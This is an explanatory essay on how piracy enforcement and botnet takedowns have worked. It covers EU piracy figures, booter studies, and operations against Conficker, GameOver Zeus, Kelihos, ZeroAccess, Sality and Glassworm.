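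Music is the best argument that legal supply did more than enforcement to reduce copying. In 2023 the average internet user in the European Union made 0.6 visits a month to pirate sites for music and 5.1 for television, according to *Online Copyright Infringement in the European Union*, a presentation from the EU's Intellectual Property Office (Bornas Cayuela, 2026). Courts and police had acted against both kinds of piracy. But one music subscription covers most popular songs, while television series and sports are divided among competing services. Europol has named this fragmentation as a cause of piracy, according to TorrentFreak's *Europol Predicts Drop in Online Piracy*.

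The visit counts exaggerate the contrast, because a person can play a downloaded song for years but may return to a site for every episode of a series. Still, legal supply had clearly grown by then. Eurostat figures in The Brussels Times' *Streaming surged to Europe's top pick as music and news lag* (2026) show that 32.7 percent of EU internet users paid for film, series or sports streaming in 2025, and 23 percent paid for music.

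The British blocking data also contain evidence of growth that enforcement can't explain. In the model Danaher and colleagues used for 2014, visits to legal services rose by about 14 percent among people who had never used the blocked sites. Some of that rise may have been extra viewing in winter, but the total was larger than the 7 to 12 percent they attributed to the blocks.

Supporters of enforcement reply that a legal service gains customers both when it improves and when the free alternative becomes harder to use. A randomized experiment by Sivan, Smith and Telang supports them. When the researchers moved pirate links lower in search results, people became more likely to watch films legally. Both groups had access to the same legal services, so a new service could not have caused the difference. Reimers, an economist, found that sales rose by 15 percent for books whose pirated copies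 a private company had removed from websites and search results.

Enforcement and better legal services may both have reduced copying, and the closures are consistent with both explanations. Enforcement appears to help when copies become hard to find and a good legal service is available, but the measured gains for film and streaming were modest and nobody tracked them for long. Legal supply probably did more over the longer run, especially for music. No study has separated the two effects over a whole decade, so that judgment rests more on the broad pattern than on any single experiment.

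### Piracy with servers again

Piracy has not declined steadily, though EU internet users visited pirate sites an average of 9.2 times a month in 2024, down from 10.2 in 2023, according to Bornas Cayuela. The office buys these estimates from MUSO, a company that tracks piracy. The estimates count visits, not films watched or songs copied.

The office began including software and publications in 2021, which makes the longer trend easy to misread. Before that, it counted only film, music and television, and recorded declines of 20 percent in 2018, 6 percent in 2019 and 34 percent in 2020, to 5.9 visits a month, according to Wolters Kluwer's *EUIPO publishes report on Online Copyright Infringement in the European Union*. In 2023, the same three categories totaled 6.6 visits a month. If the estimates are comparable, piracy of films, music and television grew by about an eighth in three years,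 even as site blocking spread and legal streaming became common.

In Italy, where internet providers blocked more than 100,000 sites in a year, 37 percent of people said they had pirated films, series or other video in 2025, a lower share than in either of the two previous years. The piracy figures come from a survey for FAPAV, the audiovisual industry's anti-piracy group, which took them as a sign of success, according to *Italy* (Pekic, 2026). But the survey had no comparison country, and people may be less willing to admit to piracy once they expect punishment.

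How people pirate has changed more clearly than how much they pirate. BitTorrent users have to install software and usually wait for a download, while a streaming site is about as easy to use as YouTube. Peukert and colleagues say this is why file-hosting sites overtook peer-to-peer networks. In Germany by 2011, according to a survey cited by Aguiar and colleagues, 80 percent of people who used unlicensed film and television services relied mainly on cyberlockers and streaming sites, and only 2 percent mainly on BitTorrent.

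Many people now pay for piracy through illegal IPTV services, which send television channels over the internet to subscribers. The EU's visit counts mostly miss these services because the counts include only visits to their sign-up pages. Mediavision, a media-industry consultancy, estimated that about 1.2 million homes in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, nearly one in ten, had illegal IPTV in spring 2026 and spent about €20 a month on it (Telecompaper, *Nordic TV piracy access rate reaches 1 home in 10 in spring 2026*).

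Other services make money from advertising. In 2025, the EU office monitored 5,671 infringing or high-risk websites, which displayed 12.7 billion advertisements (Mann, 2026, *Report reveals prevalence of rogue website advertising*). Unlike Gnutella users, subscribers to illegal IPTV depend on an operator, and police can look for that operator's servers and bank accounts.

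## How do police cut a botnet off from its command servers?

Like an illegal IPTV service, a botnet with command servers depends on machines that its operator has to keep running. But most operators give the malware more than one way to find a replacement server. If police leave even one of them working, the operator can use it to send the infected computers new addresses and undo the rest of the takedown.

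Police and security companies therefore try to cut every route at once. They did this in mid-2014 against CryptoLocker, a program that encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom, and GameOver Zeus, the botnet that installed it.

### The order of an operation

Analysts first run the malware on an isolated computer, watch what it connects to, and take the code apart to find server addresses, encryption keys and fallback instructions. CryptoLocker's domain generation algorithm produced 1,000 names a day across seven domain endings, according to *Botnet Takedowns*, a presentation by Addis and Garrick, who worked on the case. The names depended on the date, so analysts could compute the list for any future day.

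Police then list every route by which orders could arrive, including other malware on the same computer. For example, the Cutwail botnet sent spam containing a small program that downloaded GameOver Zeus, which could then install CryptoLocker. If police had seized only CryptoLocker's servers, the operator of GameOver Zeus could have installed something else on the same machines.

Lawyers have to find someone with the power to close each route. In 2014, US court orders required four American registries to point the .com, .net, .org, .biz and .info names at a sinkhole. Those orders had no force abroad, so the British registry flagged suspicious registrations for manual review and the Russian one blocked the names. Court orders also required 20 American internet providers to block the names, in case a registry missed some.

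The changes have to happen at almost the same time, because an operator who sees one server disappear can use another to send new instructions. Police seized servers in 11 countries while the registries redirected the domain names. Europol staff covered the early shift and the FBI the late one, and security companies stood by to handle surprises.

Infected computers then contact the sinkhole, which records their internet addresses. Defenders pass the addresses to internet providers and national response teams, who can warn the owners. As with Sality, the number of addresses is only a rough guide to the number of victims. The Conficker botnet appeared in 2008. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review for the US Department of Homeland Security, gives its size as about 6 million addresses and between 5 and 13 million computers.

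After the 2014 operation, the number of British addresses contacting the sinkhole fell by two-thirds as people downloaded antivirus tools. Addis and Garrick ended by asking what would happen when the court orders expired, a question they had not solved. An infected computer keeps generating new domain names for as long as it runs, so someone has to keep blocking them.

### McColo and the missing routes

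McColo was a Californian hosting company that housed the command servers of several large spam botnets. After the journalist Brian Krebs showed McColo's internet providers evidence of what its customers were doing, the providers disconnected it on November 11, 2008, without any involvement from courts or police.

The botnets run from McColo sent more than 75 percent of the world's spam, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009). Spam fell immediately when McColo went offline, though reported drops ranged from 5 to 90 percent. Spamhaus, an anti-spam organization, measured about 60 percent fewer delivery attempts. It thought the lowest figures came from companies that counted spam only after their blocklists had removed most of it.

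Recipients probably noticed less of a change than the 60 percent figure suggests, because much of the spam that stopped would never have reached anyone. Clayton's *How much did shutting down McColo help?* examined the mail arriving at a medium-sized British internet provider. Before the closure, the provider discarded 900,000 messages on some days because their addresses didn't exist. Afterward it discarded about 50,000 a day, as Clayton's research group reported on its blog, Light Blue Touchpaper (2009).

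After losing their servers, the operators still had a way to reach the infected computers. A few days later, McColo got back online for several hours through another carrier, Telia, and the computers started sending spam again. Thousands of computers in the Rustock botnet probably received updates during that time, according to eWeek's *McColo Shutdown Strands Tons of Zombies*.

Another botnet, Srizbi, had a domain generation algorithm as a fallback. The security company FireEye worked out which domain names the algorithm would generate and registered them before the operators could. It saw attempts to reach Srizbi's command server from more than 450,000 internet addresses. The Rendon Group reports that this worked for about two weeks, until FireEye could no longer pay for the names and the operators regained control.

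Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels bounce back* (2008) reports that by the end of November, one company put spam at less than half its earlier level and another at about two-thirds. Spam returned to its old level in the second half of March 2009. Four months of reduced spam was a good result for disconnecting a single company, but nobody had arrested the operators or cleaned most of the infected computers.

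### Conficker and the registries

Conficker began spreading by itself through a flaw in Windows in November 2008. Every day, each infected computer generated 250 domain names from the date and tried to contact all of them. Like Sality, Conficker accepted only files signed with its operator's private key, so defenders who registered one of the names could count the infected computers but not command them.

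A second version of Conficker in December produced another 250 domain names a day. Researchers at first bought the names like ordinary customers, but buying 500 a day would have cost thousands of dollars daily for as long as the botnet existed, according to CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and Industry Response* (2009). FireEye had just failed against the Srizbi botnet for the same reason.

The registries could solve this problem because they didn't have to buy the names. At a meeting in Atlanta on February 3, 2009, the companies that ran .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz agreed to block Conficker's names themselves. ICANN waived its usual fee for each registration. China's registry soon agreed to block the .cn names. When Microsoft and its partners announced the effort on February 12, they had already secured every name for the next ten days.

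The operator responded within weeks with a new version of Conficker. From April 1, it would compute 50,000 domain names a day across 110 endings, according to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009), although The Rendon Group also gives a figure of 116. Each infected computer would try only 500 of the names, chosen at random, once a day.

### Why blocking most of the names is not enough

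If the operator manages to register just one of the 50,000 names each day, each infected computer has a 500 in 50,000 chance of trying that name, so about 1 percent of the computers reach the operator on any given day. The antivirus company Symantec calculated the same figure and called it idealized, partly because some computers are switched off.

The share grows if the operator repeats this every day. The chance that a computer misses the operator's name 30 days in a row is 0.99 to the 30th power, or about 0.74, so about 26 percent of computers will have connected at least once. If the defenders fail to block ten names a day instead of one, the operator reaches about 95 percent of the computers in 30 days, even though the defenders have blocked 99.98 percent of the names.

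In the older versions, each infected computer tried the whole list of names, so the operator could use a single missed name to reach every infected computer online that day. The new version let the operator reach fewer computers through each name, but made it much harder for defenders to block all the names. At retail prices, registering 50,000 names would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a day.

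ICANN had about three weeks to contact more than 100 registries, most of them run by or for individual countries. It had never tried to coordinate all of them in an emergency, and one registry accused it of making threats. Most cooperated, but some wouldn't act without a court order. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), written by ICANN's security technologist, notes that even a one-day delay can undermine the response when the list of domain names changes daily. Some of the names the worm computed belonged to real websites, so volunteers had to check them individually, and they shut down a few legitimate sites by mistake.

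The registries could automate much of the work. InternetNews reported in *Conficker* that Afilias, which ran .info, had blocked more than 300,000 domain names before April 1 and expected to pass a million within the year.

On March 10 and again on March 17, the defenders failed to register a name on the older lists, and more computers downloaded the new version. Nearly a million eventually moved to it. The new version could also pass files from peer to peer, and SRI International, a research institute that analyzed the malware, wrote that defenders had no equivalent way to stop this. In April, infected computers received a program that sent spam and sold fake antivirus software.

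The working group considered its effort a success because the operator never regained control through domain names. But about seven million computers were still infected in October 2009. It is also unclear how much the blocking deterred the operator, since the publicity or Microsoft's $250,000 reward may have done so instead. The Rendon Group notes that the operator didn't seem to have tried very hard. Piscitello concluded that blocking names does not scale, because an operator can lengthen the list of names with a small change to the code, while defenders must persuade another registry for each new domain ending.

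### TrickBot, Lumma and Operation Endgame

TrickBot began as malware for stealing bank passwords and became a common way for ransomware gangs to get into company networks. In September 2020, the US military's Cyber Command sent infected computers a false configuration file that listed each computer's own address as its command server. The next month, Microsoft used a federal court order in Virginia to have hosting companies disable TrickBot's servers, arguing in part that the malware copied Microsoft's code.

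The operators added servers, and Microsoft targeted those too. By October 18 it had disabled 120 of the 128 servers it had identified. But new campaigns followed, and TrickBot was again among the most common malware in 2021. Its operators shut it down in early 2022. Microsoft had mainly wanted to prevent ransomware attacks on the US election in November 2020, and a disruption of a few weeks was enough for that.

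Lumma Stealer, which its developers rented to other criminals, copied passwords and other data from victims' computers. In May 2025, Microsoft obtained a court order in Georgia covering about 2,300 domain names, and the U.S. Department of Justice seized the sites where customers logged in. Microsoft had found 394,000 infected Windows computers in the previous two months. The main developer, believed to be in Russia, remained free and began rebuilding within days. By July, Lumma was targeting about as many accounts as before, according to the security company Trend Micro.

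Europol coordinates Operation Endgame, which is aimed at disrupting criminals repeatedly rather than once. Its rounds have targeted the malware that criminals use to get into a network before stealing data or installing ransomware.

| Round | Servers taken down or disrupted | Domain names seized or disabled | Action against suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Over 100 | Over 2,000 | 4 arrests |
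| May 2025 | About 300 | 650 | 20 arrest warrants |
| November 2025 | Over 1,025 | 20 | 1 arrest |

Some of the targets came back. Bumblebee, which installs other malware, reappeared about five months after the first round, and police acted against it again in the second. DanaBot, a target in May 2025, returned that November. *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026) reports that police seized servers of StealC, a rival of Lumma, in June 2026 and dismantled another 102 in November.

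Investigators have also used seized customer records to find the people who rented the malware. That may do more lasting damage than seizing a server, because customers have to wonder whether the next service will expose them too. But Europol's totals don't show how many ransomware attacks the seizures prevented.

### What attack-for-hire services reveal

Researchers have better measurements for booters, which are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. These attacks flood a victim's internet connection with traffic. A month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20, and many customers are young people trying to disconnect their opponents from online games. Booters often bounce their traffic off badly configured servers. Researchers run decoys that look like these servers, so they can count attacks every week without relying on the police.

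In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) modeled the weekly number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for growth and seasonal changes. They found five periods when attacks fell well below the expected level and matched each to an event.

| Event | Type of action | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | Loss of a place to advertise | −30% | 13 weeks |
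| Sentence in the vDOS case, December 2017 | Sentence | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Webstresser closed, April 2018 | Seizure of one service, with arrests | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentence in the Mirai case, October 2018 | Sentence, alongside other disruption | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI operation, December 2018 | 15 domain seizures and 3 arrests | −32% | 10 weeks |

Collier and colleagues looked for drops first and for explanations afterward, rather than running a controlled experiment, so some of the drops might have had other causes. Their list also mixes different types of action, and the evidence varies by type.

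**Domain seizures.** In December 2018, police seized the domain of a booter, a site that sells DDoS attacks. Three days later, the site was again among the world's million most popular, under a spare domain its operator had registered in June, and customers could log in with their old accounts (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, *DDoS Hide & Seek*, 2019).

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied a larger campaign. In December 2022 the FBI seized the domains of 48 booters, and American and British authorities arrested seven people. Twenty-five of the booters returned, half of them within 19 hours. Their new sites attracted 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than the old ones, and attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 percent. But attacks recovered within about six weeks, as new booters opened and two very large ones carried on. Attacks often dip around Christmas, so the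 campaign may have caused only part of the drop.

A second round of takedowns in May 2023 hit 11 booters, nine of them for the second time. All 11 returned, and the number of attacks did not change significantly. Vu and colleagues suggest that the first round may have driven out the less committed operators, leaving those prepared to start again.

Nobody has isolated the effect of arrests. In December 2016, police in 13 countries arrested 34 people suspected of using booters, but attacks were already low after the HackForums closure. The two operations in the table that included arrests also included seizures. Collier and colleagues say it is an open question whether a takedown needs arrests to work.

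Sentencing booter operators had inconsistent effects on attacks. Attacks on Britain and Russia fell after the vDOS sentence, but those on the United States and Germany barely changed. The two-year sentence given to the operator of another booter, Titanium Stresser, in April 2017 did not coincide with any significant drop.

From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid for Google advertisements telling people who searched for booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, that such attacks were illegal. Only people in Britain saw the advertisements, so the United States can serve as a comparison. Attacks had been growing in both countries during 2017. While the advertisements ran, growth stopped in Britain and sped up in the United States. Attacks in Britain began rising again a few months after the campaign ended.

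The comparison makes this the most convincing of the four results, although it covers only one campaign in one country. Vu and colleagues report that the campaign cost a few thousand pounds and that similar advertisements elsewhere in Europe had mixed results. It seems to have discouraged newcomers, many of whom thought booters were legal, whereas the developers of Lumma and TrickBot already knew their work was illegal.

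## How were botnets without a central server stopped?

A peer-to-peer botnet has no command server for police to seize, so defenders have broken these botnets by posing as infected computers and changing the other members' peer lists.

Rossow and colleagues explain in *SoK* that any peer-to-peer botnet is vulnerable to this because its members have to cooperate with computers they know nothing about. Checking identities securely would require an authority that every member trusted, and that authority would be a hub.

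An operator without a central server can still sign orders so that infected computers reject anyone else's, as the operators of Sality and Conficker did. All four families of peer-to-peer botnet active in November 2012 used signed orders. The operators of Storm, the 2007 botnet, didn't sign theirs, and researchers showed in 2008 that anyone could make its computers run a program. Defenders couldn't send the later botnets an order to uninstall the malware, and could only change which computers were in contact with each other.

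### How defenders rewrite a peer list

Analysts first take the malware apart to learn how members format and encrypt their messages. They then write a program that gives the same replies as an infected computer. The attack itself has three steps, according to Rossow and colleagues:

1. Defenders announce their sinkholes to as many members as possible, so that the sinkholes' addresses get onto peer lists.
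2. They overwrite or invalidate the addresses of other infected computers until the sinkholes are the only working entries left.
3. They block any backup route through which the operator could send new addresses.

The botnet's own maintenance does much to spread the sinkhole's address. Members regularly check whether the computers on their lists still respond, and they request fresh addresses from one another. A sinkhole that always responds correctly looks like a reliable member, so other computers keep its address and pass it on. The sinkhole can then reach computers behind firewalls, which defenders can't contact directly.

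*Gameover Zeus* (Sandee, Werner and Peterson, 2015) shows one infected computer's peer list before and after such an attack. The list held the addresses of ten other infected computers before the attack and only two addresses afterwards, both belonging to sinkholes.

Defenders have to change the peer lists throughout the network, because computers that are cut off individually can reconnect. Rossow and colleagues tested this by isolating single computers from live botnets. Those behind firewalls could not reconnect unless the malware had a backup route. Publicly reachable computers recovered quickly, because other members still had their addresses and could send them new entries.

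Filling the lists with dead addresses would also stop orders from spreading. Rossow and colleagues prefer sinkholes because they record which computers are infected and leave defenders with a connection they can use if the operator fights back. But a sinkhole is easy to spot because so many members contact it, and the operator may attack it.

### Four botnets compared in 2013

Rossow and colleagues built small versions of the attack and tried them on all the peer-to-peer botnets then active. The results varied widely.

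| Botnet | Main use | What affected the attack | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelihos | Spam | Members accepted a complete replacement list | Relatively easy |
| ZeroAccess | Click fraud and installing malware | Members favored the newest entries | Feasible over time |
| GameOver Zeus | Stealing banking passwords | Members blocked overactive addresses and had fallback domains | Difficult |
| Sality | Installing other malware | Members favored others with a good record | Difficult |

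Botnets were generally harder to disrupt when their members limited how much an unfamiliar computer could change, kept a record of which computers had been reliable, or had another way to receive orders. Encrypting the messages made little difference, because analysts could recover the encryption method and keys from the malware.

A botnet's resistance to sinkholing was a poor guide to how long it lasted. ZeroAccess was one of the longest-lived families in the study, even though the researchers could completely overwrite its peer lists. They found no way to remove existing entries from the peer lists of Miner, a botnet that used infected computers to produce bitcoins, but it stopped operating after about eight months. A botnet's lifespan also depends on whether anyone thinks it is worth attacking and whether its operator thinks it is worth running.

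The study is not fully independent of the operations that followed, because one of its authors, Tillmann Werner, worked for CrowdStrike, which later helped disrupt three of the four botnets. But the team tested its methods on live networks and reported failures as well as successes, so its conclusions can be compared with what happened next.

### GameOver Zeus

GameOver Zeus appeared in September 2011. Its operators used stolen banking passwords to take between $10,000 and $6.9 million at a time, and total losses passed $100 million. They had three ways of reaching the infected computers and could have used any one of them to restore the other two.

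Infected computers passed on new settings every day and new versions of the malware every week through the peer layer. Stolen passwords and direct commands traveled through a proxy layer. The operators appointed some infected computers as proxies, and these exchanged data with rented servers that connected to the operators' own machines. An infected computer that had gone seven days without an update tried a set of built-in addresses and then the fallback domain names, where it could get a new peer list.

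Rewriting the peer lists alone would have stopped updates from spreading, but the computers would still have sent stolen passwords to the proxies and taken commands from them. If defenders had taken over only the proxies, the operators could have announced new ones through the peer layer. If the fallback domains had stayed open, isolated computers would have looked there for a new peer list about a week later.

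After more than a year of preparation, the FBI and its partners attacked all three on Friday, May 30, 2014, in Operation Tovar. While some of the team rewrote the peer lists, internet providers handed over control of the proxies. The providers' help was essential because an infected computer switched to a new proxy only when its current one stopped working. The team also pointed the fallback domains at a web server that gave out the team's own peer list, so a computer that tried to escape the sinkholes would have ended up back with the team.

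The defenders also disrupted the operators' servers to keep the operators from responding in the first few hours, according to CrowdStrike's *GameOver* (2014). Evgeniy Bogachev, the Russian whom American prosecutors charged as the botnet's leader, still noticed within an hour. Elliott Peterson, who led the FBI's investigation, said the team "fought it out with him online" for four or five hours before winning control. He said in Motherboard's *How the FBI Took Down the Botnet Designed to Be ‘Impossible’* that the team had needed fewer than ten members of its own inside the botnet.

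### How many computers did it free?

Participants in the operation gave very different figures for the botnet's size. Peterson told Motherboard that it contained about 300,000 infected computers when the FBI took it over. Thomas Grasso of the FBI and Alan Neville of Symantec put the number at 500,000 to 1 million in their joint presentation, *Working Together* (2015). CrowdStrike said five days after the takeover that the operation had quarantined more than 2 million, and called that a lower bound.

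The figures probably measure different things. CrowdStrike removed duplicate addresses and duplicate identification numbers but didn't say what period its count covered. Rossow and colleagues saw as many as 25,000 computers join the botnet in a single day in 2012, while others left. A count of every computer seen over several months could therefore be much larger than the number infected at any one time.

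Monitoring data that Grasso and Neville published for September 2013 to April 2014 showed a fairly steady network of hundreds of thousands of infected computers. That fits Peterson's figure of 300,000 better than CrowdStrike's, so 300,000 is probably the best estimate of how many computers Bogachev lost control of on May 30.

Peterson said about 30,000 computers were still infected in August 2015, which would be a fall of 90 percent in a little over a year. He credited the FBI and the security companies that helped victims clean up, although some owners would have replaced their computers anyway.

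Investigators had identified Bogachev partly because the same internet address appeared in the records of his personal email account and the administrator's account on the gang's website. A similar mistake exposed the owner of KickassTorrents. Bogachev, however, was in Russia, beyond the reach of American police. The US government offered $3 million for information leading to his arrest, but no country has announced that it has arrested him.

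On July 10, 2014, less than six weeks after the takeover, the security company Malcovery reported that spammers were distributing a new version of GameOver Zeus. It used a new domain generation algorithm to find its command servers and had no peer-to-peer layer, perhaps because defenders had just shown that they could control that layer. The new version could not reconnect to the computers held by the sinkholes, so its users had to infect computers again. Grasso and Neville noted in 2015 that infections showed signs of rising.

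### Kelihos: the same botnet, rebuilt

The operator of Kelihos repeatedly lost botnets and built new ones. Researchers sinkholed the first version in September 2011 and the second in March 2012. Another attempt followed in 2013, and by that summer a fifth generation was running.

In each case the sinkholes could hold only the computers they had captured, and the operator could still infect others with a new version that the sinkholes didn't control. The new version didn't need to be much better. Rossow and colleagues found that the third version used essentially the same peer-to-peer messages as the first two, and they expected the same attack to work on it.

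Kelihos emerged in late 2010 as a replacement for Waledac, a botnet that Microsoft and its partners had disrupted a few months earlier. CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet* identifies the Russian spammer Pyotr Levashov as the main figure behind Kelihos, Waledac and Storm. If that is right, he stayed in business for a decade while researchers and companies attacked three successive botnets of his.

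Spanish police arrested Levashov in April 2017, and the FBI and CrowdStrike rewrote the peer lists of the fifth Kelihos botnet at about the same time. CrowdStrike soon counted 50,541 infections contacting the sinkhole, compared with an estimated total of 50,000 to 75,000 infected computers. The Shadowserver Foundation, which took part in the operation, reported in *Kelihos.E Botnet* (2017) that the defenders took over the entire peer-to-peer network. Levashov pleaded guilty in an American court in 2018, and no sixth generation of the botnet is known to have appeared.

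The obvious difference between the 2017 operation and the earlier attempts is the arrest, which removed the person who would otherwise have rebuilt the botnet. But this is a single case, and the 2017 operation may also have been more thorough.

### ZeroAccess: an update before the attack

The operator of ZeroAccess changed the botnet before defenders could finish preparing. From April to June 2013, Symantec tested a plan to sinkhole the botnet, which then had 1.6 to 1.8 million infected computers on an average day, most of them in two separate networks. On June 29, the operator updated one of these networks with code that made its peer lists much harder to manipulate.

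Symantec thought that published research might have prompted the update. Rossow and colleagues had published their findings about ZeroAccess in May, though they left out details that operators could have used directly.

Symantec began sinkholing the other network on July 15. According to Grasso and Neville, the update had cut the number of computers Symantec could target to about 900,000. In the week that followed, the sinkholes held about 460,000 of the 797,235 computers in that network, or 58 percent. That was between 26 and 29 percent of the whole botnet's size in May. The operation freed many computers, but the presentation's headline, "GAME OVER FOR ZEROACCESS!", was premature.

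ZeroAccess also had a more centralized part to attack. Its orders traveled from peer to peer, but it depended on ordinary servers for click fraud, in which infected computers imitated people clicking on advertisements. In December 2013, Microsoft, the FBI and Europol moved against those servers, and the operator stopped the fraud soon afterward. The infected computers could still communicate, however, and in January 2015 the security company Dell SecureWorks reported that a much smaller ZeroAccess botnet had resumed click fraud.

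Rossow and colleagues judged Kelihos and ZeroAccess the easier botnets to sinkhole, but both survived at least one serious attempt. Kelihos survived because its operator could rebuild it by infecting new computers, while the operator of ZeroAccess was able to keep it going by updating the malware on computers that were already infected.

### Sality

Sality's operator couldn't update the existing network in the same way. The malware spread by attaching itself to program files, which carried it to other computers through shared folders, USB drives and downloads. A new version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files. CrowdStrike concluded that releasing it would have split the botnet instead of upgrading it, so that every weakness in the botnet's peer-to-peer messages was permanent.

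The Sality botnet consisted of two separate networks, version 3 and version 4. The same operator ran both, but they used different keys and incompatible messages. Version 4 fixed a serious flaw in the way version 3 downloaded files, but it never replaced version 3. In one day in November 2012, 95,809 internet addresses contacted a member that researchers had planted in the version 4 network, about a tenth of the number for version 3. Both networks were still active 14 years later, so defenders had to isolate each of them.

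The operation against Sality on August 31, 2026 relied on how infected computers checked their peer lists every 40 minutes. A peer that answered gained reputation, while one that didn't lost it and eventually dropped off the list. Because Sality never checked identities, CrowdStrike's sinkholes could build a good reputation by answering correctly.

Removing the genuine members was harder because Sality let newcomers replace only entries with a poor reputation. Rossow and colleagues had found a way in 2013 to invalidate even well-rated entries, but it worked only on publicly reachable computers. They called Sality "extremely resilient to sinkholing." CrowdStrike, which describes its method only in general terms, also invalidated genuine entries during the regular checks, starting with the super-peers that connected the other members.

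Most of the infected computers were behind firewalls or home routers, which let in replies but not uninvited messages. CrowdStrike therefore had to wait for each computer to contact a sinkhole during its own checks. The sinkhole's reply then emptied the computer's peer list. A computer that was always on made 36 rounds of checks a day, but one that was switched off could not be isolated until its owner turned it on.

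Isolation left the malware running. For about eight years, Sality had mainly installed EggJagger, a program that replaces any cryptocurrency address the user copies with the operator's, so that a victim who pastes it pays the operator by mistake. Copies of EggJagger already installed may keep doing this without new orders. Sality can also keep attaching itself to files, since it never needed the operator's help to spread.

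### Why did Sality last 23 years?

The 23-year figure counts from 2003, when Sality appeared as an ordinary file-infecting virus. Rossow and colleagues date its peer-to-peer version to early 2008, so the decentralized network itself lasted 18 years. Europol had been working on the case since 2017, Kapko (2026) reported in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*.

Werner, who worked on both this operation and the 2013 study, called the operation the most complex botnet takeover that CrowdStrike had ever done, according to The Next Web (2026). But technical difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because GameOver Zeus was also difficult to stop and lasted less than three years.

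Police probably had less reason to spend years on a complicated operation against Sality because less money was at stake. CrowdStrike estimates that EggJagger, one of the programs Sality installed, stole at least $150,000 in cryptocurrency, compared with more than $100 million in losses from GameOver Zeus. Sality's total damage was higher than EggJagger's because it installed other malware too. Sality also cost its operator very little to run, since it spread without phishing campaigns or hired spammers and the infected computers relayed its commands for free.

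When CrowdStrike acted in 2026, the botnet had already shrunk to about 15,000 machines, presumably because people had replaced old computers and antivirus programs had removed the malware. Europol put the botnet's peak at more than a million infected machines and counted 11 million internet addresses over its lifetime, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *International Operation Disrupts Sality P2P Botnet*. (Kapko reports 11 million devices rather than addresses, but one device can use many addresses.)

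CrowdStrike told reporters that the operation could not be undone. The U.S. Department of Justice was more cautious, saying that the botnet had been disrupted, and The Record said it was unclear whether the operator could rebuild it or set up something new. CrowdStrike's claim is plausible for the peer-to-peer network itself. Rossow and colleagues found that Sality had no built-in backup route and that isolated computers behind firewalls could not recover by themselves.

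However, Rossow and colleagues also warned that Sality might recover through malware it had installed earlier, if any of those programs could download new ones. They advised checking for this before any attempt at sinkholing. CrowdStrike took down the web addresses in Sality's latest orders, but it has not said whether older malware on victims' computers could still receive instructions from elsewhere. CrowdStrike also owns the sinkholes, so outsiders have little way to check how many computers it reached.

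### Glassworm's borrowed directories

Glassworm, a botnet that infected software developers' computers, was decentralized in a different way. Its infected computers got their malware from rented command servers, without keeping peer lists or relaying orders to each other. Its operators published the directions to those servers in places that police could not easily close.

The operators had been active since at least early 2025. They hid malware in add-ons for code editors and in code packages that programmers download for use in their own software. They used the passwords they stole to plant more malicious code in over 300 repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Each developer they compromised potentially gave them a way to reach everyone who used that developer's software.

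CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) describes four channels. The first three helped infected computers find a server or its settings, and the fourth was the server itself.

| Channel | What the operators put there | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Solana, a public blockchain | Server addresses in notes attached to transactions | Nobody, once recorded |
| BitTorrent's distributed hash table | Settings filed under a key built into the malware | No single company |
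| Google Calendar | Parts of server addresses in the titles of events | Google |
| Rented servers | Malware to download | The hosting company |

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers store. Anyone can read the notes in it, and nobody can delete one without changing every copy. The Solana blockchain was Glassworm's main channel and the others were backups, according to SecurityWeek's *GlassWorm Botnet Disrupted*. One backup was the distributed hash table that had replaced BitTorrent's trackers, so closing it would have disrupted file sharing by millions of people who had nothing to do with Glassworm.

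Defenders faced much the same problem as with GameOver Zeus. If a hosting company had shut down the rented servers, the operators could have rented new ones and published their addresses on Solana. If Google had deleted the calendar events, the computers could still have looked in two other places. CrowdStrike, Google and Shadowserver therefore acted against all four channels simultaneously at 14:00 UTC on May 26, 2026.

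CrowdStrike reports that infected computers can no longer receive instructions or new malware, and that all of them now contact an address it controls. It does not explain in its post how the partners dealt with the two channels that no company could switch off. They could not have erased the notes on Solana. Since the computers now contact CrowdStrike, the partners presumably gave them a new address through at least one channel, but CrowdStrike doesn't say which.

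Researchers had already shown with Storm how to interfere with a distributed hash table. Defenders could work out the labels under which the botnet would look for orders, then add their own members next to those labels in the directory. Lookups then ended at the defenders' computers, so Storm's computers could not find their command servers. This method blocks particular entries and leaves the rest of the directory working. CrowdStrike does not say in its post whether the partners used it against Glassworm.

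The post also gives no number of infected computers, so readers can't judge the size of the operation or compare it with the others. CrowdStrike refers to the authority of law enforcement in general terms but names no police force, court order or suspect. It thinks the operators are probably in Russia, because the malware shuts itself down on computers set up for Russia or neighboring countries and contains comments in Russian. It says others could imitate both signs, though.

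The operators may be able to do further damage without the botnet, because they had already stolen developers' passwords, which will keep working until the developers change them. The operators could use the passwords to put new malware into popular packages and infect more computers. The operator of Kelihos similarly infected new computers after each takedown.

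## How many members must be removed to break up a decentralized network?

In its August 2026 operation, CrowdStrike cut Sality's computers off from each other without removing any of them. An attacker can also break up a network by removing members until the rest can no longer reach one another. In 2000 and 2001, physicists worked out how many members that takes, using the internet as their main example. The number depends heavily on whether the attacker removes members at random or picks the ones with the most links.

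The theory uses two measurements. A member's degree is the number of links it has to other members. The largest connected part is the biggest group whose members can all reach one another, directly or through others. A network has broken up when this group contains only a tiny share of the members.

### Random removal

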